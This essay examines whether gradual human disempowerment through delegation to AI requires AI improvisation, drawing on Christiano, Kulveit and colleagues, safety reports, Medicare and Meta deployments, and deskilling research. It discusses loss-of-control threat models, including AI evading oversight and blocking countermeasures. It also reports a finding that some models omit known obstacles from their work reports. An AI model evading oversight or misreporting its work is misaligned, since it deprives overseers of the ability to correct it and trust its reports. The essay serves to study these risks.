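# Does gradual disempowerment through delegation to AI require improvisation?

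## The scenarios and what counts as improvisation

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose lasting influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI systems, without a coordinated seizure of power by those systems. Firms, agencies and armies hand over tasks to save money or time, competitors follow, and after enough years the people nominally in charge can no longer change much. Proponents contrast this with the better-known takeover scenario, in which a powerful AI system quickly outwits its makers.

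A common reassurance about both scenarios is that AI systems may be too poor at unfamiliar problems to disempower people. They learn from enormous collections of examples, and critics have long argued that they do well on problems that resemble those examples and badly on the rest. Running a society, and above all taking control of one from people who object, looks like a long series of problems with no close precedent. Someone who trusts this reassurance can delegate freely for as long as tests keep showing the weakness, but has reason to worry much sooner if ordinary competence is enough for gradual disempowerment.

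### Who holds that weakness at novelty makes AI safe

The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about a joint study with the Technical University of Darmstadt, states the view most plainly. It says that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and therefore pose no existential threat. After thousands of experiments, the team attributed the models' abilities to memory, command of language and in-context learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, called it a mistake to fear that a model would do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful. She said the results did not mean that AI is no threat at all, only that the evidence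 did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills associated with specific threats.

Others hold related views. The interviewer in *Raphaël Millière on Generalization* paraphrases Millière, a philosopher, as disregarding existential risk from AI because of possible limits in how deep learning understands, combines and generalises what it has learned. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the broader claim that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible.

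Tayyar Madabushi's later position is narrower than the one in the press release. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) still hold that LLMs solve tasks by extrapolating from their training data, but they limit the claim to text-only models. They exclude agents, which act over many steps, and models coupled to tools, because the added feedback and computation can change what a system can do. Institutions that want to hand over whole jobs will mostly use agents with tools, so the narrower claim leaves out many of the systems that matter most.

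The 2024 inference has another gap, unrelated to which systems it covers. The claim that LLMs cannot acquire new skills implies that they pose no existential threat only if the threat depends on a new skill. That is plausible when a machine has to outwit its makers, but much less obvious when a city council hands over payroll, then procurement, then the first draft of the budget to AI.

### Two accounts of a slow loss

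*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has two parts. Part I, the whimper scenario, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote has no quick way to measure which help is good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more effective, because it can search through far more strategies than any campaign office could try, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure.

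Institutions therefore come to pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to customers, and police forces pursue low complaint numbers and a reported sense of security. In Christiano's account, each proxy works for a time and then stops serving its purpose, so that the police end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. At first people notice and improve the measure or ban the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning and must themselves proceed by trial and error, which again needs a measurable target. Populist pushes for reform are misdirected, states that sharply slow the process fall behind economically and militarily, and many people do get richer for a while. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

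Trial and error does most of the work in this story, and it can produce new behaviour without anyone understanding the problem. It needs many attempts, a way of scoring them, and errors cheap enough to survive. That counts against the idea that the whimper scenario needs improvisation. Still, Christiano does not assume feeble machines. He writes of new forms of reasoning with which human reasoning cannot compete, and of manipulation that keeps improving. (Part II adds systems that seek influence for its own sake and a cascade of failures after a shock.)

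Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, work the idea out at length for the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has six core claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and markets broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought in order to function.
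3. The less the systems need people, the weaker both forms of influence become.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one spreads. Economic power can buy policy, for instance, and policy can yield more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

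The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit control. People exercise explicit control through ballots, boycotts, strikes and regulation. Implicit control is influence they have without using it on purpose. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and a general who depends on soldiers has to give orders that they will carry out. AI could remove this implicit control even if people could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people. Their partial precedent for a state that needs its people less is the rentier state, which depends on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to its citizens. The precedent is partial because rentier states still need human officials and police.

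The paper concludes that people and institutions following their local incentives can drive the whole process without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". The AI systems do need a great deal of skill, since the argument supposes that they outcompete people in almost all societal functions, including decision making. Part of what people do in those functions is cope with the unforeseen, so something has to take over that part or make it unnecessary. The paper notes that firms can copy AI systems for the price of the computing and rapidly retrain them for new tasks. Rapid retraining might therefore reduce the need for the systems to improvise.

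*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose effective agency and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. It defines effective agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and rates it on a scale from 0 to 1. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control is not enough. The permanence condition makes novelty harder to ignore, because the loss has to last through wars, epidemics, inventions and reform movements that nobody foresaw, unless people have by then lost the means to use the openings that such events create.

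### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, distinguished passive from active loss of control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing the systems because they trust them. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. According to the report, researchers had paid the most attention to unintended active loss.

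The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote. The main text defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The footnote limits the discussion to active scenarios. It describes passive loss of control as broad adoption of AI that undermines human control through over-reliance, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy. That section is mainly about individuals and covers topics such as declining skills, undue trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on chatbots. It raises the possibility that such losses could add up across economic and political systems, but calls this highly speculative and says that methods to detect or measure the effect are lacking. The scenario closest to gradual disempowerment therefore now falls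 mostly outside the report's treatment of loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities an AI system would need for active loss, including evading oversight, executing long-term plans and preventing other actors from taking countermeasures. People trying to shut a system down will do things it did not encounter in training, so a system that cannot handle surprises will probably fail. In February 2026, the report said that agents "often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles". In May, METR, which measures the length of task AI agents can complete, published new results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimated that the length of task the system completes about half the time is 16 hours or more of skilled human work. A long task is not necessarily an unfamiliar one, so this does not settle how well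 agents cope with surprises, but the February statement can no longer be assumed to hold for the best systems.

As both editions describe it, passive loss of control involves no surprise, because speed, opacity and misplaced trust are enough to cause it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues, in more general terms, that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption by AI may be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research on systemic loss of control alongside research on systems that undermine control.

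Most of gradual disempowerment is passive, but some of it doesn't fit neatly. In Christiano's story, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals eventually works against large-scale attempts at repair, even if no system has decided to resist them. The active/passive distinction does not settle whether this resistance requires more than routine behavior.

### Improvisation, familiar competence and fluid intelligence

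In everyday speech, to improvise is to make do, but organisation studies uses the word more exactly. In 1998 the management scholars Christine Moorman and Anne Miner defined improvisation as the degree to which composing an action and executing it converge in time. A jazz soloist composes and performs at once, while a theatre company writes and rehearses a play before performing it. Most office work lies somewhere between.

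Timing alone is too weak a test for AI, because a system can respond instantly with something it has practised many times. Improvisation in the full sense also requires the response to be new, appearing in neither the system's training nor the institution's existing practice. A harbour master whose computers have failed meets both conditions if she directs ships by radio and invents the procedure as she goes. A laboratory that spends two years designing a vaccine against a new virus is not improvising, even though the vaccine is new. Nor is a call-centre program that picks one of 400 stored replies, even though it responds quickly.

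Under the timing condition, a developer that collects its system's failures, retrains it and releases a new version a month later has not improvised, however new the result, because it composed first and executed afterwards. Many people would want to count this as improvisation. If the month shrank to an hour, the process would hardly differ from improvisation. Moorman and Miner's definition allows for this because it treats improvisation as a matter of degree.

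Familiar competence is skill at tasks that resemble those on which developers trained a system, or those that an institution already performs. The resemblance can be fairly loose. Bonial and colleagues describe models that read one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), and then interpreted new uses of it correctly, although the phrase could not have been in their training data. They class this as understanding, and distinguish it from applying knowledge where the relevant generalisation is not already given. A student who has learned what a verb is can recognise a familiar word as one, whereas a linguist who examines a new language has to work out what its parts of speech are. Bonial and colleagues cite tests that altered familiar tasks, for example by moving arithmetic to base 9, as evidence that LLMs fall short of what the linguist does. Models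 did clearly worse on the altered versions, though better than chance. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for judging the limits of current systems.

It is also hard to tell which tasks are familiar to a model, because outsiders seldom know what a developer's training data contain. A task that looks new may not be. For this reason, Bonial and colleagues ask benchmark authors to document any overlap between their tasks and training data. They also say it would count against their account if a model kept applying knowledge correctly under tests that explicitly rule out help from its training data.

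Psychology has an older pair of terms for nearly the same contrast. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through problems on which earlier learning offers little help, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained from earlier learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles to test machines on unfamiliar tasks, made a related distinction for AI in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which depends on how much experience and prior knowledge it needs to become good at something new. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task, so a high score on that task is little evidence of how well the system would cope with the next one.

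In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to "improvise and adapt" in situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared one for. He describes current AI as following a strategy of preparing for everything so that intelligence is never needed, which he thinks must fail because the world keeps changing. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2024 what would change his mind about LLMs, he said he would need to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a truly novel task. He later told Fast Company that models were lost in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, because they lacked the fluid intelligence people use to figure such games out. That example has weakened since September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra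 on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up.

Even if Chollet is right that nobody can prepare a system for everything, an institution built on such systems need not break down. It can tolerate unprepared cases that are rare or cause little harm, and pass the others to someone else. The outcome then depends on who or what is available to handle them.

### Four places where novelty can be dealt with

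In a hypothetical case, an insurer lets an AI system settle household claims. A storm then damages thousands of roof batteries of a new type that neither the system's training nor the company's manual addresses.

The AI system may handle the new situation as it arises. It works out a reasonable settlement from the policy wording, the engineers' reports and the first few cases, and pays it the same afternoon. This depends on something like fluid intelligence, and if the answer really is new, it counts as improvisation in the full sense.

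Human staff may handle the unusual claims instead. The system flags them because they fit no category, or enough customers complain, and an experienced adjuster decides what to pay. The system then doesn't need to be able to handle new kinds of claims itself. But someone or something has to notice that the claims are unusual, and the insurer must have kept an adjuster who still knows the work.

Retraining handles the case later. The developer collects the disputed claims and the settlements that held up, then releases a version of the system that handles roof batteries routinely. Until then, the insurer pays such claims wrongly or slowly. Retraining therefore suits situations where the company can survive the errors and the cases will recur. It also needs correct answers to train on, or at least a usable way to score answers.

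Selection among many organisations can produce a workable practice that nobody designed. Thirty insurers treat the batteries differently because their old rules differed. Some lose money and shrink, while those whose rules happen to suit the new claims grow, and after a few years most of the market follows rules that work. This process is slow and wasteful. It also needs variety, so it offers little help to a country with one army, and none where a single failure is irreversible.

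These routes reinforce one another. By autumn, the developer can be training the model on decisions the adjuster made in spring, and selection favours insurers that retrain quickly. Sometimes nobody deals with the novelty. The insurer overpays and absorbs the loss, and the batteries go out of fashion. Human institutions survive many surprises this way without solving them, and it would be odd to hold automated ones to a higher standard when asking whether they could persist.

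### Three readings of "requires improvisation"

The claim that gradual disempowerment requires improvisation can mean three things. On the AI reading, an AI system has to improvise while events unfold. On the institutional reading, either a person or an AI system in the institution has to improvise. On the process reading, the AI systems, staff, developers and competing organisations together have to produce new responses, by whatever means.

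The AI reading implies the other two, but not the reverse. The process reading is easy to accept, because a lasting loss of influence would have to span decades and conditions will change in that time. But it stretches the word "improvisation", because retraining separates composing from executing and selection involves no composing. Under the institutional reading, people could do all the improvising and still lose their influence, because handling exceptions gives them no say over the rest.

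Each reading needs different evidence. Tests with unfamiliar puzzles are relevant to the AI reading. Records of who handled the exceptions in offices that had already automated their routine work would be useful for the institutional reading. Histories of industries that adapted even though nobody in them had worked out the answer would be useful for the process reading.

AI's weakness at novelty is reassuring, as the University of Bath press release infers, only on the AI reading, where an AI system itself has to supply the missing skill. Chollet's point that the world keeps producing new situations supports the process reading. People can easily mistake it for support for the AI reading if they forget the adjuster, the retraining and the rival insurers. Kulveit and colleagues deny the AI reading when they write that the process needs no agentic action by AIs. The institutional reading remains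 possible, because the managers and officials who follow their incentives in the paper's story may still have to improvise a good deal.

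## How routine decisions pass to AI and which cases are left to people

Every account of gradual disempowerment begins with delegation, so the first question is whether delegating requires people or AI systems to improvise. The answer depends largely on which decisions an organisation hands over. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described a way of sorting decisions that still predicts fairly well which ones organisations hand over first.

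### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and has a definite procedure, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. An organisation facing a nonprogrammed decision has no specific procedure and must fall back on its general capacity for "intelligent, adaptive, problem-oriented action". Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote these definitions and stress that Simon meant the two types as ends of a continuum.

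According to Simon, a problem may lack a set procedure because it has not arisen before, because its nature is elusive or complex, or because it is so important that it deserves individual treatment. Only new problems are unfamiliar in the sense that matters for improvisation. Courts have sentenced murderers for centuries, for example, and people still make that decision because its consequences are so serious. The decisions people still make are therefore a poor guide to what is unfamiliar to AI systems.

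Simon also split each decision into three phases: intelligence (looking for situations that call for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (picking one). Gorry and Morton argued that a computer can take over the whole decision if all the phases follow rules. In simple stock control, for example, when stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to reorder and the computer places the order. If only some phases follow rules, the computer takes those and a manager keeps the rest.

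In 1971 this meant that a programmer had to be able to write the rules down. A machine-learning system can instead learn from past decisions, such as 50,000 settled claims, even if none of the clerks who settled them could state the rule they followed. As a result, far more work can now be automated, but it still has to be work with precedents. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) anticipated that, as the technical problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

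### From advice to exceptions

Suppose a benefits office brings in an AI system for disability claims. Delegation could proceed as follows.

| Step | What the AI system does | What the official does | What has moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Marks missing evidence and likely problems | Reads the file, decides, writes the letter | Part of the intelligence phase |
| Drafting | Writes a proposed decision with reasons | Reads the file, then edits or rejects the draft | Most of the design phase |
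| Default | Supplies a decision that stands unless someone changes it | Intervenes only to disagree | Choice, in most cases |
| Bulk approval | Presents decisions in batches | Glances at each case and approves the batch | Choice, in all but name |
| Exceptions only | Decides routine claims and passes on those it cannot classify | Decides what the system passes on | Choice, and the sorting of cases |

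An office can stop at any of these steps or skip some of them. The change from AI drafting decisions to AI making them by default is easy to miss, because the official's screen may look the same before and after. After the change, agreeing takes no effort, but an official who disagrees has to do extra work and perhaps write an explanation.

When officials see only exceptions, they also rely on the AI system to identify them. If they read every file, they could notice an odd claim themselves. A system that handles novelty poorly might treat an unfamiliar claim as a familiar one, giving the claimant a wrong decision without disrupting the office's work. Such failures can do a lot of harm without interrupting delegation if the people harmed have little power to object.

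### Why organisations take these steps

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to hand work to AI. Under competitive pressure, a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind rivals that let AI systems make faster decisions about investment or supplies. AI labour also scales more easily than human labour, since an expert needs years of training and cannot work around the clock. Gaps in regulation widen the difference in cost, because employers owe their staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Finally, when people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill, which makes the handover more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

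The paper lists geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and enhanced control as reasons for states to delegate to AI. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind those that give more power to AI. An AI system can apply a new regulation almost at once and more consistently than thousands of officials. It may also appeal to rulers because, if they can control it, it will not build its own power base, take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

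These arguments concern what organisations have reason to do, and they are stronger for some organisations than for others. A benefits office faces little competition, since claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere, but a tight budget can have the same effect. None of these incentives depends on AI being good at unfamiliar problems, and all of them are strongest for high-volume work with plenty of precedents, where the savings are largest and mistakes are easiest to find.

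### How review becomes nominal

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 cases a year, 90,000 of them routine. An AI system drafts the routine decisions, and officials need 10 minutes to check each draft against the file. That takes 15,000 hours a year, the work of nine to ten people at 1,600 hours each. The drafts are nearly always right, so managers raise the daily target, leave vacancies unfilled and ask for a button that approves a whole page of cases. Once the average check has fallen to 20 seconds, reviewing the 90,000 cases takes 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year.

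None of this required a new idea. Targets, hiring freezes and software updates are ordinary management tools, and the AI system does the same work at the end as at the beginning. An official still approves every decision, but nobody can read a file in 20 seconds, so approval means little more than that the draft looked normal. If 2 per cent of the drafts are wrong, an official who approves 180 cases an hour will see three or four wrong ones in that hour and have almost no chance of identifying them.

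The agency could have made better use of its 500 hours by fully checking 3,000 randomly chosen cases for 10 minutes each. At the same error rate, this would uncover about 60 mistakes and show managers what kinds of mistake the system makes. But the other 87,000 decisions would then have no human approval, which a law requiring a person to sign each one would forbid. A requirement intended to keep people in control can therefore lead an agency to choose the kind of review from which it learns least.

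If each of the other 10,000 cases takes an hour, these cases made up 40 per cent of the officials' work when review was thorough and make up about 95 per cent of it now.

### Two recent deployments

In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states. It covers a limited set of treatments, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes. Doctors either ask for approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI to examine the requests and issue initial decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, and a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had invited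 applications from companies that already managed such approvals for other insurers.

WISeR thus leaves refusals to people, whether or not the case is unusual. Cohere Health, which handles Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that is hostile to the pilot, quotes that statement and an estimate by federal and company officials that 62 per cent of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt. Examining each of the remaining 38 per cent properly would be a lot of work for clinicians.

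Whether they do is in dispute. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinicians with heavy workloads frequently defer to the AI, a tendency known as automation bias. The payment terms add to the suspicion, because each company receives a percentage of the savings from reduced spending, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CMS believes the companies' real incentive is to get each decision right the first time, and it can cut payments to a company with deficient denials or remove it from the pilot. CMS has used some of its authority, so people still had some control above the level of the single case. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that within three months CMS had sent requests for information or corrective action plans to at least four of the six companies.

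Together, the decisions have large effects. A research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of AI, because having to ask permission deters some doctors whether a person or an AI reviews the request.

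Traditional Medicare had largely done without advance approval, so the AI systems mostly added a layer of checking instead of replacing human reviewers. The services covered by WISeR made up 5.3 per cent of 2024 spending under Part B, the section of Medicare that pays for outpatient care, according to a figure from the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. That figure is national, but the pilot runs in only six states.

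The launch required some improvisation. CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and started it about seven months later, and some companies were still adding features in the spring. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association said in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* that doctors "just sort of had to figure it out". Doctors, clinic staff and the companies' own engineers worked things out as they went along. Delegation went ahead while patients and clinics bore much of the burden of the rough start.

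Meta reviews new products and features for privacy, safety and security risks before release. In 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta intended to automate 90 per cent of this work, according to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues" (NPR, carried by WYSU, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told the IAPP that AI was not making risk decisions at the company. This is consistent with Meta's reply if fixed rules, rather than AI, settle the low-risk cases.

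By March 2026 Meta was describing a larger role for AI. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI now does a first pass in most cases. It fills in documents, looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, and suggests remedies. The programme conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Experts check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact cases. The stated goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default", which is close to a definition of the default step. Protti doesn't report how long the experts' checks take or how often they overturn the AI's first pass, the two figures that would best show whether the review is still substantial.

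Meta decides which products people review partly by how novel they are, so it needs a reliable way to identify novel products. A feature that resembles fifty earlier ones on the intake form may still create a new kind of harm when hundreds of millions of people use it.

### What the remaining work does to people

People who handle only the exceptions may become worse at handling them. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which she called an "arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

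Bainbridge thought that people do badly at both. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Checking a computer's decisions also poses a more basic problem. If the organisation installed the computer because it considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify each decision in time and can judge only whether it seems acceptable. The official with her 20 seconds per case is in much the same position.

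Taking over is harder still. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who has not been running the process also doesn't know its current state, which is why manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet when the operator has to step in, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge wrote that operators can devise successful new strategies only if they know the process well. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

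The argument is weaker for offices than for power stations, because a benefits claim can usually wait until tomorrow and an official can look up what she has forgotten. But the point about later generations still applies fully, since experienced caseworkers learned to recognize odd claims by handling thousands of ordinary ones.

### Evidence of skill loss

Bainbridge relied mainly on studies of process control, while recent research covers doctors and programmers. The best-known study followed 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before its introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, according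 to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

After the introduction, the centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI at random, so doctors could not have saved the easier patients for the tool. But the comparison of the earlier and later periods is observational, and something else may have changed between them. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. This is weak evidence, because a centre with an unusually good first period would tend to fall back anyway. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and focused without it. If so, part of the drop may be a lapse of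 attention, which should be easier to reverse than lost skill.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In the trial, 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The trial measured learning on one short task, so it is better evidence of how newcomers fail to gain a skill than of how experts lose one.

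The other study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in 2018, involved no AI but comes closer to institutional delegation. Accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks that the organisation had good reason to think they could still do.

These studies support Bainbridge's claim that unused skills weaken, though the samples are small and none tested how people cope with unfamiliar cases. There is less direct evidence on bulk approval. The claim that clinicians in the Medicare pilot approve AI decisions with little review comes from critics. Data on how many minutes clinicians spend on each denial, and what share of AI recommendations they reverse, would test that claim much better than general arguments about automation bias.

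### Is control of the exceptions enough?

A defender of delegation can answer that people keep the control that matters if they decide the exceptions. Appeal courts hear a small fraction of cases, but their rulings guide how the rest are decided. A clerk who applied the same table of benefits for 30 years never had much power, so society loses little when a machine applies it instead. Protti makes a similar claim about Meta, where people make the rules for using and overseeing the AI system. Simon's distinction gives this view some support, because in a programmed decision the procedure had largely fixed the outcome before any clerk saw the case.

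Appeal courts' control over lower courts depends partly on losing parties being able to appeal, which stops a lower court from hiding its mistakes. In an exceptions-only office, the AI system determines which cases officials see. Claimants can complain, but complaining takes effort. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that doctors in Arizona spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation about a denial, then waited weeks for it. Appeal rulings also bind later cases, while an official's decision on an odd claim does so only if the office uses it to correct the system. Where that happens, the defender has a good point, because a few hours of human judgement then shape thousands of outcomes. Those decisions may also let a newer version of the system take over similar exceptions.

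Appeal judges have usually also spent years on ordinary cases. Officials who join the agency after the handover will not have that experience, and their time for exceptions can shrink in the same way as the time for routine review did. A manager who sees staff spending an hour on each unusual case can offer them an AI summary, then a draft, and then a target of 20 minutes. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same thing happening at the top of government, where politicians nominally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

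This erosion is not inevitable, and preventing it may take little time. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for rare events has to teach general strategies. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, might require the greatest investment in training. In the illustrative agency, officials work 10,500 hours a year after the handover. If they spent another 1,050 hours, a tenth of that time, deciding routine cases from scratch, they would use about 7 per cent of the 14,500 hours saved. Nobody has shown that this much practice would be enough, and Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the endoscopy study, says that there is not yet an established remedy for deskilling.

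A public agency with a secure budget could easily afford that 7 per cent. A firm with thin margins might not be able to if its rivals skip the practice, and in a typical year it would see no benefit from paying. The people best placed to improvise in unfamiliar situations would then be losing that ability, while the organisation's ordinary results gave it no reason to worry.

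## How unfamiliar cases become familiar through retraining

When a kind of exception recurs, people don't have to keep handling it. If staff record how they resolved it, a developer can build the solution into the next version of the AI system, which then handles such cases as routine without having improvised.

### From exception to routine

Suppose the storm damaged customers' roof batteries in March. The insurer's AI system cannot classify the claims and passes them to an adjuster. She reads the policy wording, phones an engineer and decides that a cracked casing counts as storm damage but a gradual loss of capacity does not. By May she has settled 60 claims. A colleague writes down her rule and reasons, and notes which settlements customers successfully disputed. The developer receives these records in June, and in August a new version of the system settles battery claims without the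 adjuster.

The quickest way to pass on the adjuster's answer is to add a paragraph to the system's written instructions, which may take an afternoon. A tool, such as a program that looks up the replacement price of each battery model, takes longer to build but saves the system from working out the price each time. Training on the settled claims usually takes longest, and is most useful when the adjuster's decisions follow a pattern she cannot put into words.

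Robot experiments suggest that an AI model can achieve a lot through instructions and tools, without any change to the model itself. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test in which AI models control a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions, then faced scenes with a different layout and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts, although no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment, the group Robocurve gave Astra better software for controlling physical robot arms but left the model unchanged. Astra went from standing three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts to succeeding in all 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though ten attempts is a small sample.

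The cycle also depends on AI agents reporting their work honestly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If an agent works around a problem and leaves it out of the report, nobody learns there was an exception to resolve.

### How many kinds of case remain uncovered

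Let *r* be the number of new kinds of case that arrive each year. Let *T* be the retraining time, which runs from the first appearance of a new kind to the release of a system that handles it. If both are steady, the number of kinds that have appeared but that the system cannot yet handle is

*r* × *T*.

With *r* = 200 and *T* = one year, 200 kinds are uncovered at any moment. If *T* falls to three months, the number falls to 50. Likewise, if four customers enter a shop each minute and each stays for ten minutes, there are 40 inside. Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law.

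If 200 new kinds of case appear each year and each produces 20 cases a month, people have to handle 48,000 cases a year when *T* is one year, but only 12,000 when it is three months. Faster retraining therefore removes much of the repetitive work, but people still have to find a first answer for each of the 200 new kinds.

The formula assumes that the developer eventually covers every kind. If the developer never covers a tenth of them, 20 more are left permanently uncovered each year, which adds up to 200 after ten years unless some die out. The formula also assumes that *r* is steady. If AI speeds up economic change so much that 800 new kinds arrive each year, an institution with a *T* of three months again has 200 uncovered kinds.

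Training a model is only one part of *T*. Suppose the insurer needs eight weeks to notice that battery claims are unusual, three to settle on a rule and eight to see whether customers dispute the results. The developer then needs five weeks to build and test a new version, and the insurer needs two to install it. *T* is then 26 weeks, and cutting the developer's five weeks to one only reduces it to 22. In a benefits office that discovers wrong refusals only on appeal a year later, *T* may exceed a year however fast the developer works.

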